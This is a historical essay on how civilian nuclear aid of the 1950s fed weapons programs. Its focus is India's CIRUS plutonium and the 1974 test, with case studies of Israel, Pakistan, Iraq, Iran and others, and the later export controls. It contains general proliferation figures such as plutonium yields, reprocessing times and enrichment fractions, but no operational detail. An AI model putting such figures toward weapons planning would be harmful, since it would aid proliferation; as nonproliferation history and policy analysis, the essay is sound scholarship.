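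The plant could handle 30 tons of used fuel a year, about three times what CIRUS would normally discharge. Bhabha had a civilian reason for wanting plutonium. In 1958 he had presented a plan in which ordinary reactors would make plutonium, later reactors would burn it, and India would finally run on thorium, which it had in abundance. But in 1964 the plutonium-burning reactors were many years off. India's first power station, at Tarapur, was going to use American fuel under safeguards. For the next few years, research would need only small amounts of plutonium, which India could have bought abroad.

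In May 1964 the State Department learned that the operators of CIRUS were changing its fuel every six months, which was short for a research reactor but about right for making plutonium suited to weapons. In *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, Hughes (1964), who ran the department's intelligence bureau, told the secretary of state that the Indian government had made the "first deliberate decision in the series leading to a nuclear weapon". He meant a decision to have the plutonium available on demand. According to an editorial note to Denney's *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, Hughes allowed that training or some other technical reason might explain the short cycle, and he saw no evidence of work on a weapon itself.

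### China's test and India's decision

Five months later China exploded its first bomb, which probably didn't greatly surprise anyone in New Delhi. Sarkar reports that in June 1961 the American embassy described Nehru's government as aware that a Chinese bomb was coming and apprehensive about it. Embassy officials already suspected that Bhabha and the defense minister wanted a bomb for India.

In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed that the United States help India test a nuclear device, so that the first Asian country to test one would not be communist. Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea because it would have broken with American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. In October 1962 China and India went to war over their border, and India lost.

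After the Chinese test, Indian officials argued openly about whether to build a bomb too. On 24 November 1964, Narayanan, the head of the foreign ministry's China division, argued in *India and the Chinese Bomb* (1964) that Indian weapons could be justified and would benefit both the country and the international system. Parliament was debating the question the same day. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the governing Congress party was split, with a bare majority in favor of a weapons program. Three days later, members voted down an opposition motion to build weapons. But the new prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, then told them that he had just met Bhabha and that they agreed India should develop nuclear explosives for peaceful engineering. Both wings of his party could accept this position, and India kept to it for the next ten years.

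The work lost its sponsors when Shastri and Bhabha died in January 1966. India looked to other countries for protection instead. In 1967 President Johnson told an Indian envoy that he supported the idea of security guarantees against nuclear attack. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified records, no agreement followed, partly because India concluded that such promises would not protect it in a nuclear conflict.

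Sources disagree about how far the government had moved toward a bomb by 1968. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* presents a note from the files of P. N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, as evidence of a strategic case for the bomb by about that year. Joshi (2017) replied that most Indian government papers from 1964 to 1970 suggest the opposite, and that the note did not reflect policy. Joshi's argument seems stronger, because a note in an adviser's file shows only that somebody made the case, and India did not act on it for several years.

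India's decision to build a nuclear device probably resulted from the events of 1971, when India fought Pakistan, President Nixon sided with Pakistan, and his adviser Henry Kissinger went secretly to China. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* quotes a reconstruction by the historian George Perkovich, which he calls conjecture. In his account, support for building the device was firm by late 1971, concentrated work on the components began in the spring of 1972, and Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* dates her approval to 7 September and puts the team at about 75 scientists and engineers, led by the physicist Raja Ramanna.

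### What the suppliers knew

In June 1968, six years before the test, Canadian inspectors visited CIRUS and were unsettled by data suggesting that India was on its way to a device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). The Indian government insisted that it was free to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosives, as the National Security Archive records. Canada and India now openly disagreed about what the 1956 promise meant, and the agreement did not specify how to settle the dispute.

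Around September 1970 India stopped giving out figures on its plutonium production, which the Wilson Center's documents describe as a "blackout". This led Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau to warn India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device.

The Americans came to the same view that autumn. In September 1970 the State Department telegraphed the embassy in New Delhi that the technology of peaceful explosives was "indistinguishable" from that of weapons, and that it would not count a peaceful explosion made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful purpose under the heavy-water contract. The Americans told India this in a formal note on 16 November, but India disagreed.

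So both suppliers had plainly stated their reading of the agreements three and a half years before the explosion, and India could not later claim a misunderstanding. But India had not accepted the new reading, and it is a separate question whether a supplier can narrow the meaning of a contract ten years after signing it. In February 1972, State Department analysts expected India to claim that a "peaceful" device was consistent with both agreements.

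By then there were so many reports of a coming test that Washington reviewed the question. The analysts agreed that India could carry out a test but disagreed about almost everything else. Gray, who still ran the Canadian reactor company, returned from a visit convinced that there was "no chance" of a test while Gandhi and the head of the Indian commission were in office, and that a device would take three or four years. Other Canadian officials thought it would take a year at most. In June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to test in the Rajasthan desert. He was right about the site and nearly right about the decision, but the Americans discounted his report because it was not his ministry's official view. In August American intelligence put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even".

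An interagency study of 1 September 1972 recommended that the United States "do what [it] can to avert or delay" an Indian test. The study reached Kissinger but went no further. If Atomic Archive has the right date, Gandhi gave the final approval for the test six days after the date of the study.

Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the spread of nuclear weapons, and the intelligence agencies took their priorities from them. In the spring of 1973 an American scientist posted to Bombay reported that the Indians were keeping him away from key people and laboratories, and that they "may well have decided" to test. The report had little effect. In January 1974 the embassy judged an early test less likely than in previous years, because the Indian economy was in trouble.

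More attention might not have changed the outcome. By 1970 the suppliers could withhold very little that CIRUS needed. The reactor was running with its heavy water already inside, and India could make the fuel and had its own reprocessing plant. Canada and the United States could still threaten to stop other aid, such as fuel for Tarapur or help with the Canadian power reactors in Rajasthan. The State Department's analysts thought India's fear of losing such aid weighed against a test. But neither government seems to have told India exactly what it would lose by testing. American officials were reluctant to do so because the embassies in New Delhi and Ottawa both believed that pressure would fail or make a test more likely.

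Some of the evidence emerged only after the test. In June 1974 the US embassy in Ottawa reported that Canadian experts were going back over what they had seen (State Department, 1974). One senior official recalled overhearing a technical conversation in 1968 between a researcher in the Trombay electronics laboratory and someone from India's Defence Ministry. Inspectors privately believed that the Rajasthan power station had also produced some weapons-grade plutonium, because they knew that some fuel had been removed unusually early. Nobody in Ottawa had organized a full review, and the embassy feared that their recollections would be lost.

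The same experts guessed that India had between 50 and 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, probably nearer the top of the range. That agrees well with Rajaraman's assumptions. CIRUS would have made about 100 kilograms by the spring of 1974 at 70 per cent use from 1963, when he starts counting. India used a small part of this in the test.

### The explosion and the argument over the heavy water

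India set off the device underground near Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. On the day of the test, David Schneider, who was running the American embassy in the ambassador's absence, reviewed years of public statements by Indian officials. They had spoken of studying peaceful explosives but had not said what they would do next. Schneider (1974) concluded in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, "We find no dissimulation here."

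A nuclear device that can dig a harbor can also destroy one, as the State Department had told India, so India's claim that its explosive was peaceful had no technical basis. But the claim was not entirely false as a description of India's plans. According to the Wilson Center, India made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s. It had shown that it could build a bomb but for some years did not build an arsenal, a position later writers call a latent capability. The American embassy attributed the timing of the test to gloom in India and a wish for the country to "be taken seriously", and it expected Indians to welcome the test.

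The United States and Canada then argued about whose material India had used. *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (O'Donnell and Edwards, 2024) quotes Kissinger, then secretary of state, telling reporters that the material came "from a Canadian reactor that did not have appropriate safeguards". He did not mention the heavy water, although on the day of the test his department had sent him a report on how both countries had inadvertently helped India.

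Leventhal, who was working for a Senate committee at the time, recalled that the Atomic Energy Commission telephoned him that May to assure him that the United States had had "absolutely nothing to do with it" and that this was a Canadian problem. Officials in the Commission knew otherwise. The Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974), written in August, argued that the United States had to raise the matter with India, because it had specifically warned the Indians in 1970 against doing what they had now apparently done, and other governments would be watching to see whether it let this pass. But the paper favored waiting until India had given assurances about Tarapur, where far more American-supplied material was at stake.

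When the Senate committee raised the issue of the American heavy water in 1976, the State Department replied that it had leaked out at 10 per cent a year, so that none was left after ten years, when India made the plutonium for the test. Even at that rate, about 35 per cent of the original water would have remained. A reactor needs its full load of heavy water, so operators replace what leaks, and each year's leak is a tenth of a mixture containing less and less of the original water. Canadian officials told the committee that the real loss was under 1 per cent a year, which would leave more than 90 per cent after ten years. *Foreign Policy* gives the design figure as 0.3 per cent, which would leave about 97 per cent.

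The department's answer also depended on India having made the plutonium around 1970 or later, but CIRUS had been producing since the early 1960s, and the Trombay plant had been open since 1964.

American heavy water almost certainly moderated the CIRUS reactor when it made the plutonium for the 1974 test. India had produced its own heavy water since 1962, and by the end of the decade it had made enough to replace the American water in CIRUS. No released record suggests that it did, and it had no reason to, since India read the contract as permitting it to use the American water.

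The American role was less secret than Leventhal claimed. The "US" in CIRUS stands for the United States, and according to the Commission's memorandum, the supply was widely known and Canadian officials pointed it out publicly after the test. The U.S. government still misled Congress about it, and Leventhal credits the resulting anger for the stricter American export law of 1978. Canada had cut off nuclear exports to India soon after the test, but the United States had not.

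India went on using CIRUS for decades, apart from a shutdown for repairs from 1997 to 2003. In 2005, when the United States and India were negotiating a new agreement on nuclear trade, Leventhal wanted India to declare the reactor civilian and put its plutonium, or an equal amount from elsewhere, under safeguards. India instead agreed to close CIRUS, and did so in 2010. Rajaraman estimated that the reactor had made 342 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by the start of 2008, more than 40 times the Agency's figure for one device.

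### What India could have done without

India depended on outsiders to very different degrees for the reactor, the heavy water, the reprocessing method and the trained people, so it helps to consider each separately.

The reactor was the hardest to replace. India's own large research reactor, Dhruva, started only in 1985 and was modelled on CIRUS, according to the Global Security Review. But India was in no great hurry for a second reactor while it had CIRUS, so the 25-year gap between the two overstates how long it would have been delayed without CIRUS. The 5-megawatt reactor that Bhabha wanted in 1954 gives a better estimate. At 80 per cent use it would have made 1.3 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 8 kilograms in about six years. If Indian engineers had had one running by 1965, they could have had enough plutonium for only one bomb by the early 1970s. Britain, France or the Soviet Union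 might also have sold India a larger reactor. A delay of five to ten years in getting the first 8 kilograms seems a fair guess.

Heavy water mattered much less. India's plant at Nangal opened in 1962 and produced around 10 tons a year, so it could have filled CIRUS by about 1964. That is four years after the reactor first ran, but only about one year after Rajaraman starts counting its plutonium. The United States had also published the main methods of making heavy water by 1956.

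India had the published chemistry for reprocessing and then Vitro's drawings, and still took about five years to build the plant. France, with more experienced chemists, had needed about four. Working out the chemistry as well might have added another three to five years for India. Bhabha could perhaps have shortened that by asking the French. His department had worked with its French counterpart since the early 1950s, and he and Goldschmidt had together opposed safeguards at the conference on the Agency's charter.

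The training of people is the hardest part of the foreign help to assess. India had good physicists before Atoms for Peace, many of them with European or American doctorates. Some even went unused, because students of Meghnad Saha, a rival of Bhabha's in Calcutta, could not get jobs in the atomic energy department. But India's physicists lacked experience with reactors and plutonium, which they gained by building Apsara from British drawings, working beside the Canadians on CIRUS, and building the Trombay plant. Without that experience, every other step would have taken longer, perhaps by several years in all. It was also the only kind of help that suppliers could not have placed under inspection or asked India to return.

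These delays would have overlapped, so they do not add up. With no foreign help, India would probably have had its first separated plutonium in the mid-to-late 1970s instead of the mid-1960s.

No supplier gave India a design for the device, and the United States had kept its own weapon designs secret throughout. Ramanna's team seems to have needed about two years of concentrated work, in addition to any studies that followed Shastri's 1964 statement. Weapon design was the most closely guarded part of the technology, but it delayed India less than having to build its own reactor would have.

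### Help and decision

The Carnegie Endowment calls Canada the "true mother" of the Indian bomb. *Civil Nuclear Energy Programs and the Nonproliferation Paradox in South Asia*, from a Pakistani journal, argues more carefully that India had the whole plutonium route in place, with American and Canadian help, before China's test of October 1964. If so, that test cannot explain why India acquired it. The dates are right, since Bhabha signed with Vitro in 1959 and the short fuel cycle at CIRUS was under way by the spring of 1964. But Indian officials had been worrying about a Chinese bomb since at least 1961, so China may have been part of the reason even before the test.

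The other reading is that India's own program and choices produced the test. The best evidence is the delay. India could have separated a bomb's worth of plutonium by about 1967, even allowing three years for the used fuel to cool, but Gandhi did not approve the test until 1972, after a war with Pakistan and the American opening to China. If the supply of plutonium had driven events, we would expect a test several years earlier. Records in National Security Archive (2006) show that American agencies followed the program throughout this period, yet as late as August 1972 they could not say whether India had decided to test.

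The two readings are compatible, because foreign help largely explains why India was able to test in 1974, and the politics of the years after 1964 explain why it chose to. If the plutonium had come ten years later, India would not have had the material for the device Gandhi approved in 1972.

The help probably affected the decision too. A government that wants plutonium and has no research reactor must build one, which costs a great deal, takes years and is hard to explain to a parliament or to the neighbors. India didn't have to do this. Bhabha could accumulate plutonium inside a civilian program that answered only to the prime minister, so the expensive part was done before anyone had to choose. Shastri could tell members who had just voted against the bomb that the government would only look into peaceful explosives.

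## Other recipients, with and without weapons programs

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had given it as development aid. No other recipient used the civilian opening of the 1950s as directly, but several gained something useful for weapons. Some held imported reactor fuel that could be used in a bomb. Others learned from imported equipment, or staffed secret projects with people who had trained abroad. A civilian program also gave a government a respectable reason to buy and build things that would otherwise have looked suspicious.

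Importing a research reactor does little by itself to explain whether a country later sought nuclear weapons. American Machine and Foundry sold pool reactors producing 5 megawatts of heat to Israel, Pakistan, Iran and Greece. Israel and Pakistan now have nuclear weapons, Iran has enriched uranium nearly to weapons grade, and Greece never tried to build a weapon.

### Israel

Israel signed a research agreement with the United States in July 1955 and started its reactor at Nahal Soreq, near the coast south of Tel Aviv, in June 1960. The reactor was useful for training people but not for making a bomb, because it ran on American highly enriched uranium, which produced hardly any plutonium, and inspectors had access to it.

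Israel's weapons program depended on a different reactor. In October 1957 France secretly agreed to build a heavy-water reactor fueled with natural uranium near Dimona, in the Negev desert. French companies also supplied an underground plant to separate the plutonium. The reactor had a stated power of 24 megawatts and started up in the early 1960s. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, Rajaraman's figure for CIRUS, it could make nearly 8 kilograms in a year of continuous running, or about one bomb's worth. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water in 1959 on the promise that it would be used peacefully. Norway had the right to check on the water but made little use of that right.

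American intelligence identified the site only in 1960, when construction was well advanced. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for peaceful purposes. American scientists visited it about once a year until 1969 but never found the separation plant. Israel probably had a usable device by the war of June 1967, though it has never officially confirmed having nuclear weapons.

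Atoms for Peace trained some Israeli scientists at American laboratories and perhaps gave Israel's weapons program a little cover. Neither was decisive, because France already knew how to make and separate plutonium and was willing to supply the whole plant, so Israel could probably have built Dimona without Nahal Soreq. The conditions on American help may even have made the French offer more attractive. The United States inspected reactors and wanted the used fuel sent away, which gave a government that wanted to keep its plutonium good reason to choose another supplier.

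### Pakistan

Pakistan also joined the American program in 1955. Its research reactor near Islamabad started up in December 1965, and Canada supplied a heavy-water power station in Karachi that began operating in the early 1970s. Both were under safeguards, and neither is known to have provided material for a bomb.

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who became president after Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India, decided in January 1972 to seek a nuclear weapon. Pakistan first pursued plutonium and contracted with France for a reprocessing plant, but France backed out in 1978 under American pressure.

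By then Pakistan had another route. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, had returned home at the end of 1975 with stolen centrifuge drawings, knowing who made the parts. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms and was producing HEU at Kahuta by the early 1980s. China reportedly supplied a weapon design as well. Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998.

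American training did help Pakistan's program. Munir Ahmad Khan, who ran the country's Atomic Energy Commission from 1972 to 1991, had studied in North Carolina and at the Argonne laboratory. He was not related to A. Q. Khan. His staff prepared the uranium gas for the centrifuges and did much of the work on the weapon itself. Without people like them, Pakistan would have needed more time or more foreign help. But A. Q. Khan had trained in Europe, and the designs he took were never part of the civilian opening.

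### Iraq

In the 1950s Iraq was a Western ally and hosted a nuclear training center for the Baghdad Pact, a regional alliance that included Britain, Turkey, Iran and Pakistan. After the Iraqi monarchy fell in 1958, the center moved to Tehran and Iraq turned to the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1959 to supply a 2-megawatt research reactor. The reactor started up in 1967.

In the mid-1970s France sold Iraq a much larger, 40-megawatt reactor, Osiraq. Israel bombed it in June 1981, before it had run. Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, thinks Iraq probably intended to use it for military purposes. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and diverting it would have meant getting past French technicians and international inspectors.

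After the bombing, Iraq put much more effort into secret enrichment. It chose the magnetic method that the United States had declassified by 1956, and its engineers drew on the published literature. The method worked poorly for Iraq, which had made little enriched uranium by 1991.

Iraq still had the reactor fuel, including French fuel enriched to 93 per cent and Soviet fuel enriched to 80 per cent. The fresh and barely used fuel contained a little over 20 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms for one bomb. All the fuel was under safeguards, and inspectors checked about every six months that it was still there.

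After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraqi leaders ordered a crash program to extract the uranium from this fuel and make one bomb by about April 1991. The schedule would have let them do much of the work between inspections. Inspectors visited in November 1990 and correctly found nothing missing, because Iraq had not yet removed the fuel from its declared stocks. American-led bombing in January 1991 stopped the project. Iraq would probably have missed its deadline anyway, since its weapon design was unfinished and it also wanted to enrich some of the uranium further. But the plan showed that inspectors can count material accurately and still give very little warning.

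### Iran's American reactor

The United States and Iran signed an agreement in 1957 for technical help and the lease of enriched uranium (Nikou 2010, *Iran Primer*). The Tehran Research Reactor followed in 1967. According to NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, the United States supplied it with 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel and with hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. Fuhrmann attributes the help to a US desire to strengthen the alliance with the shah and influence Iran's oil prices.

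These quantities were small. By the IAEA's figure, the fuel contained about a fifth of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb. NTI estimates that the reactor could make no more than 600 grams of plutonium a year, so it would need more than 13 years to make 8 kilograms.

Iran also gained trained specialists, though mostly later. The well-known program for Iranian students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dates from the mid-1970s, when the shah was planning 23 power reactors, although Polskie Radio links the young scientists who went there to the 1957 agreement. Ali Akbar Salehi, who graduated from MIT in the 1970s, was running Iran's atomic energy organization in 2017, when it marked the research reactor's fiftieth anniversary.

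After the fall of the shah, Iran used the reactor for work it did not report. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes how, between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists put about 7 kilograms of uranium oxide into the reactor in small capsules as part of a project to make medical isotopes. They then processed 3 kilograms of it in shielded boxes at the same research center and separated a small amount of plutonium. The uranium was depleted, meaning it had less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and had been exempt from safeguards since 1978.

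As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, Iran had to report both the experiments and the plutonium. It admitted them only in October 2003, during an investigation of its enrichment program. Iranian officials said they had wanted to learn about the fuel cycle and gain experience in reprocessing chemistry. Electricity Forum's *Iran used plutonium longer than admitted* reports that a later agency document found the work had gone on longer than Iran had said. The agency did not link the work to weapons.

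The experiments produced far too little plutonium for a bomb, but they gave Iranian chemists some practice. The reactor's ordinary work hid the experiments well. Inspectors visited to account for the declared fuel and were unlikely to notice a few capsules of exempt uranium in an isotope project.

Iran's main route toward a weapon has been enrichment, and its enrichment equipment came from elsewhere. According to NTI's *Iran Nuclear Facilities*, Iran allegedly paid A. Q. Khan's smuggling network $3 million in 1993 for 500 unassembled centrifuges and designs for a better model. In 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had developed its enrichment program itself from open sources. Inspectors then found particles of highly enriched uranium at two sites, which Iran attributed to contamination on imported parts. So the centrifuge designs that leaked from Europe to Pakistan in the 1970s had reached a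 second country. According to Newsday, the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003, while Iran says its program has always been peaceful.

The Tehran reactor did affect enrichment in one way, because Iran cited its need for fuel as the reason for enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent. Argentina had agreed in 1987 to convert the reactor to fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent, and it later supplied 115.8 kilograms of that fuel. (NTI dates the conversion to 1987, but Iran Watch's *Teheran Nuclear Research Center (TNRC)* puts it in the early 1990s, which is probably when the work took place.) By 2009 the fuel was running low, and talks on a foreign replacement failed. Iran started the enrichment in February 2010.

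That was a large step, because of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 965 to reach 20 per cent and only about 27 more to reach 90. The reactor had therefore given Iran a civilian reason to do most of the enrichment needed for weapons-grade uranium. An article in the Deccan Herald says that the reactor's significance is symbolic and that it does not contribute to enrichment, which is right about the physics but leaves out this civilian justification.

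### Iran since June 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. This uranium would contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched the uranium further.

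On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They did not hit the Tehran reactor, but the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* lists the plant that made its fuel among the damaged buildings. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. A September agreement to resume inspections lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it void.

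The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. This time the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides left the future of enrichment to a final deal. Fighting broke out again within two weeks, and Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) reports an escalation in July, although the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum as having ended the war.

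Two rounds of bombing have left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any Council action. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said in a report of 13 November that it did not know the location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had declared at Isfahan the day before the first attack, or whether the plant held nuclear material. The agency had also seen regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium.

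Inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr during the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran says it will allow inspections elsewhere only as part of a wider agreement, and its security chief insists the uranium will stay in the country. President Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. As of early December 2026, the talks have stalled. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said there is no evidence that Iran is building a bomb, but he cannot give an assurance that its program is exclusively peaceful.

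The 1957 agreement contributed almost nothing to the missing uranium. But the agency reports that it can no longer monitor the hot cells at the Tehran reactor, so it cannot rule out reprocessing there. American suppliers delivered that equipment nearly sixty years ago, when Iran's government was friendly to the United States. The inspection rights that were supposed to make it safe now depend on the cooperation of a hostile government.

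### Six shorter cases

South Africa signed an agreement with the United States in 1957 and started a 20-megawatt American research reactor in 1965. After the United States stopped supplying HEU for the reactor in the mid-1970s, South Africa made the fuel itself. It developed its own way of enriching uranium, produced HEU from 1978 and built six bombs without using the reactor. It dismantled the bombs around 1990. The American contribution was mainly the training of South African scientists, which Fuhrmann names as civilian help that eventually assisted a weapons program. The training probably mattered more than it did in Pakistan, because South Africa had no stolen design to work from.

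Argentina and Brazil followed a similar course but stopped earlier. Argentina, which had an agreement with the United States from 1955, built its own reactors and in 1978 started a secret enrichment plant, which it announced in 1983. Brazil's first American reactor started up in São Paulo in 1957. From the late 1970s, the country's navy secretly developed centrifuges with the institute that had grown up around that reactor. The Brazilian military also dug a shaft suitable for a nuclear test, and Fernando Collor, a civilian president, closed it in 1990. Neither country is known to have built a weapon. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other, and both later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

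Taiwan received a small American reactor in 1961 and sent many students to the United States. In 1969 it bought a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor from Canada, which it ran from 1973. American officials made Taiwan stop reprocessing work in the 1970s. They made it shut the Canadian reactor after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States in early 1988. The reactor had the same basic design as India's CIRUS, but the United States could insist on these steps because Taiwan depended on American protection and on American fuel for its power stations.

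South Korea had American research reactors from 1962. In the early 1970s its government started a weapons program and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a heavy-water research reactor from Canada. American pressure ended both purchases by 1976. In 1982 South Korean scientists separated a tiny amount of plutonium from uranium irradiated in one of the American reactors, but did not report it until 2004. The experiment was much like Iran's but attracted far less attention, mainly because South Korea disclosed it and was an ally.

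Yugoslavia explored building nuclear weapons in the 1950s and again after India's test, and gave up for good in the 1980s. Its main supplier was the Soviet Union, which provided a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water reactor that started in 1959. Norway helped with reprocessing research. The most dangerous material left over was fresh Soviet fuel enriched to 80 per cent, which stayed at the Vinča institute near Belgrade through the wars of the 1990s. In 2002 an international team moved 48 kilograms of it, enough for more than one bomb, to Russia.

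### Recipients that never tried

Most recipients had no weapons program. Denmark, Portugal, Greece, Thailand, the Philippines, Venezuela and Colombia acquired American research reactors between 1957 and 1965 and used them for teaching, experiments and producing isotopes. Japan went much further and built power stations, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants. It has the latent capability to build a bomb but has chosen not to. Looking only at recipients with weapons programs therefore exaggerates the danger of civilian help, and one cannot tell by how much without also looking at countries that received little help.

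Even where the recipient had no interest in a bomb, the fuel could become a problem, because suppliers had made their agreements with governments and some of those governments fell. South Vietnam had an American reactor at Dalat. In late March 1975, with North Vietnamese forces a few days away, an American team flew in to remove the reactor's fuel.

### How much the opening mattered

In the table below, "help" means the technology, information and training that the United States, its allies and the Soviet Union released or promised between 1953 and about 1960. "Directly" means the weapons work used help for its central step. "Partly" means help supplied something the work used, or the people for a method the country had to develop itself. "Hardly" means the decisive items came, or would have come, through separate deals or theft. Nearly every country listed sent people abroad to train, so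 training alone does not count as "partly".

Israel and Pakistan, the only countries in this group besides India that still have nuclear weapons, both come under "hardly". Pakistan's placement is the most debatable, because its American-trained staff did important work. Argentina and Brazil could also move down a row, since nobody has shown how much American training helped their enrichment teams.

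| How much it mattered | Country | Grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | India | Plutonium from a Canadian reactor with American heavy water; published reprocessing chemistry | Tested in 1974; has weapons |
| Partly | Iraq | Soviet reactor fuel in the 1990 plan; published magnetic enrichment method. Much of the fuel came from France later | No bomb; war ended the program |
| Partly | Iran | American reactor used in secret plutonium work and later cited as a reason to enrich to 20 per cent. Centrifuges came from Khan's network | No known bomb; enriched uranium unaccounted for |
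| Partly | South Africa | American-trained scientists helped develop a home-grown enrichment method | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Partly | Argentina | Early training and reactor designs gave engineers the experience to work alone | Secret enrichment; no bomb |
| Partly | Brazil | Centrifuge work grew out of an institute founded around an American reactor | Secret enrichment; no bomb |
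| Partly | Yugoslavia | Soviet heavy-water reactor offered a possible source of plutonium | Gave up; no bomb |
| Hardly | Israel | France built Dimona under a separate secret deal; the American reactor played no known part | Has weapons, unconfirmed |
| Hardly | Pakistan | Centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands; American training helped the staff | Tested in 1998; has weapons |
| Hardly | Taiwan | Main reactor bought from Canada in 1969 | Stopped under American pressure |
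| Hardly | South Korea | Program relied on French and Canadian purchases that fell through | Stopped under American pressure |

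## How suppliers tightened the rules after 1974

India broke no inspection rule when it made its plutonium, because none applied to CIRUS or to the separation plant at Trombay. Over the following decades, suppliers and the IAEA closed most of the gaps India had used. They applied the new rules mainly to future exports, and they sometimes gave way when a rule was inconvenient for a government they wanted to please.

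### Inspecting everything a country has

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which closed the widest gap, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, but India had not joined when it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, describe the treaty as a bargain. Countries with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on and to pursue disarmament. The others promise not to seek nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. All members promise to share peaceful technology.

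The IAEA's earlier safeguards applied to supplied items and not to what a country built for itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member without nuclear weapons has to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, whoever supplied it. This dealt with the parallel programs that Homi Bhabha had warned about in 1956.

The treaty did not bind countries that stayed out, which included India, Pakistan and Israel. It also left enrichment and reprocessing legal, so a member can come very close to having bomb material without violating it. Iraq and North Korea both had secret weapons programs as members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. Nephew and Bowen count 191 members and say that none has developed nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty, but this is true only of finished weapons.

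### Keeping enrichment and reprocessing plants from spreading

Suppliers had long been able to undercut one another. In 1959 the United States failed to get uranium producers to require safeguards jointly, because France would not join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 exporting countries now agree on common guidelines, was more successful. Its guidelines discourage exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but they are not binding (Arms Control Association, 2026).

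The United States also tried to persuade individual countries to do without such plants. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes American talks with the shah of Iran from 1974 to 1978. The shah planned 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power and was expected to buy six to eight American reactors for an estimated $6.8 billion. The United States wanted a veto over the reprocessing of fuel it supplied. To make the veto easier to accept, it said it would view favorably a reprocessing plant that Iran ran jointly with the country that helped build it.

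The Iranians saw the joint plant as a way to impose foreign control and, according to the American ambassador, thought the idea ridiculous in the Middle East. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, supported such plants in public but privately called them a "fraud". He pointed out that the host could expel the foreign partner, which might not even protest if it had other interests to protect.

In May 1976 the Americans proposed buying back the used fuel instead. If they declined to buy it, Iran could eventually reprocess it alone. Kissinger insisted that the United States would always buy it, but the Iranians rejected this proposal too, and the shah fell before anyone signed an agreement.

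Cleary also examines Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, and concludes that American pressure worked best on governments that considered their relationship with the United States vital and believed a fuel plant would endanger it. South Korea, which relied on American protection, gave up its French reprocessing plant. Pakistan also lost its French plant but continued its program with centrifuges, so export restraint made the plutonium route harder without stopping the program.

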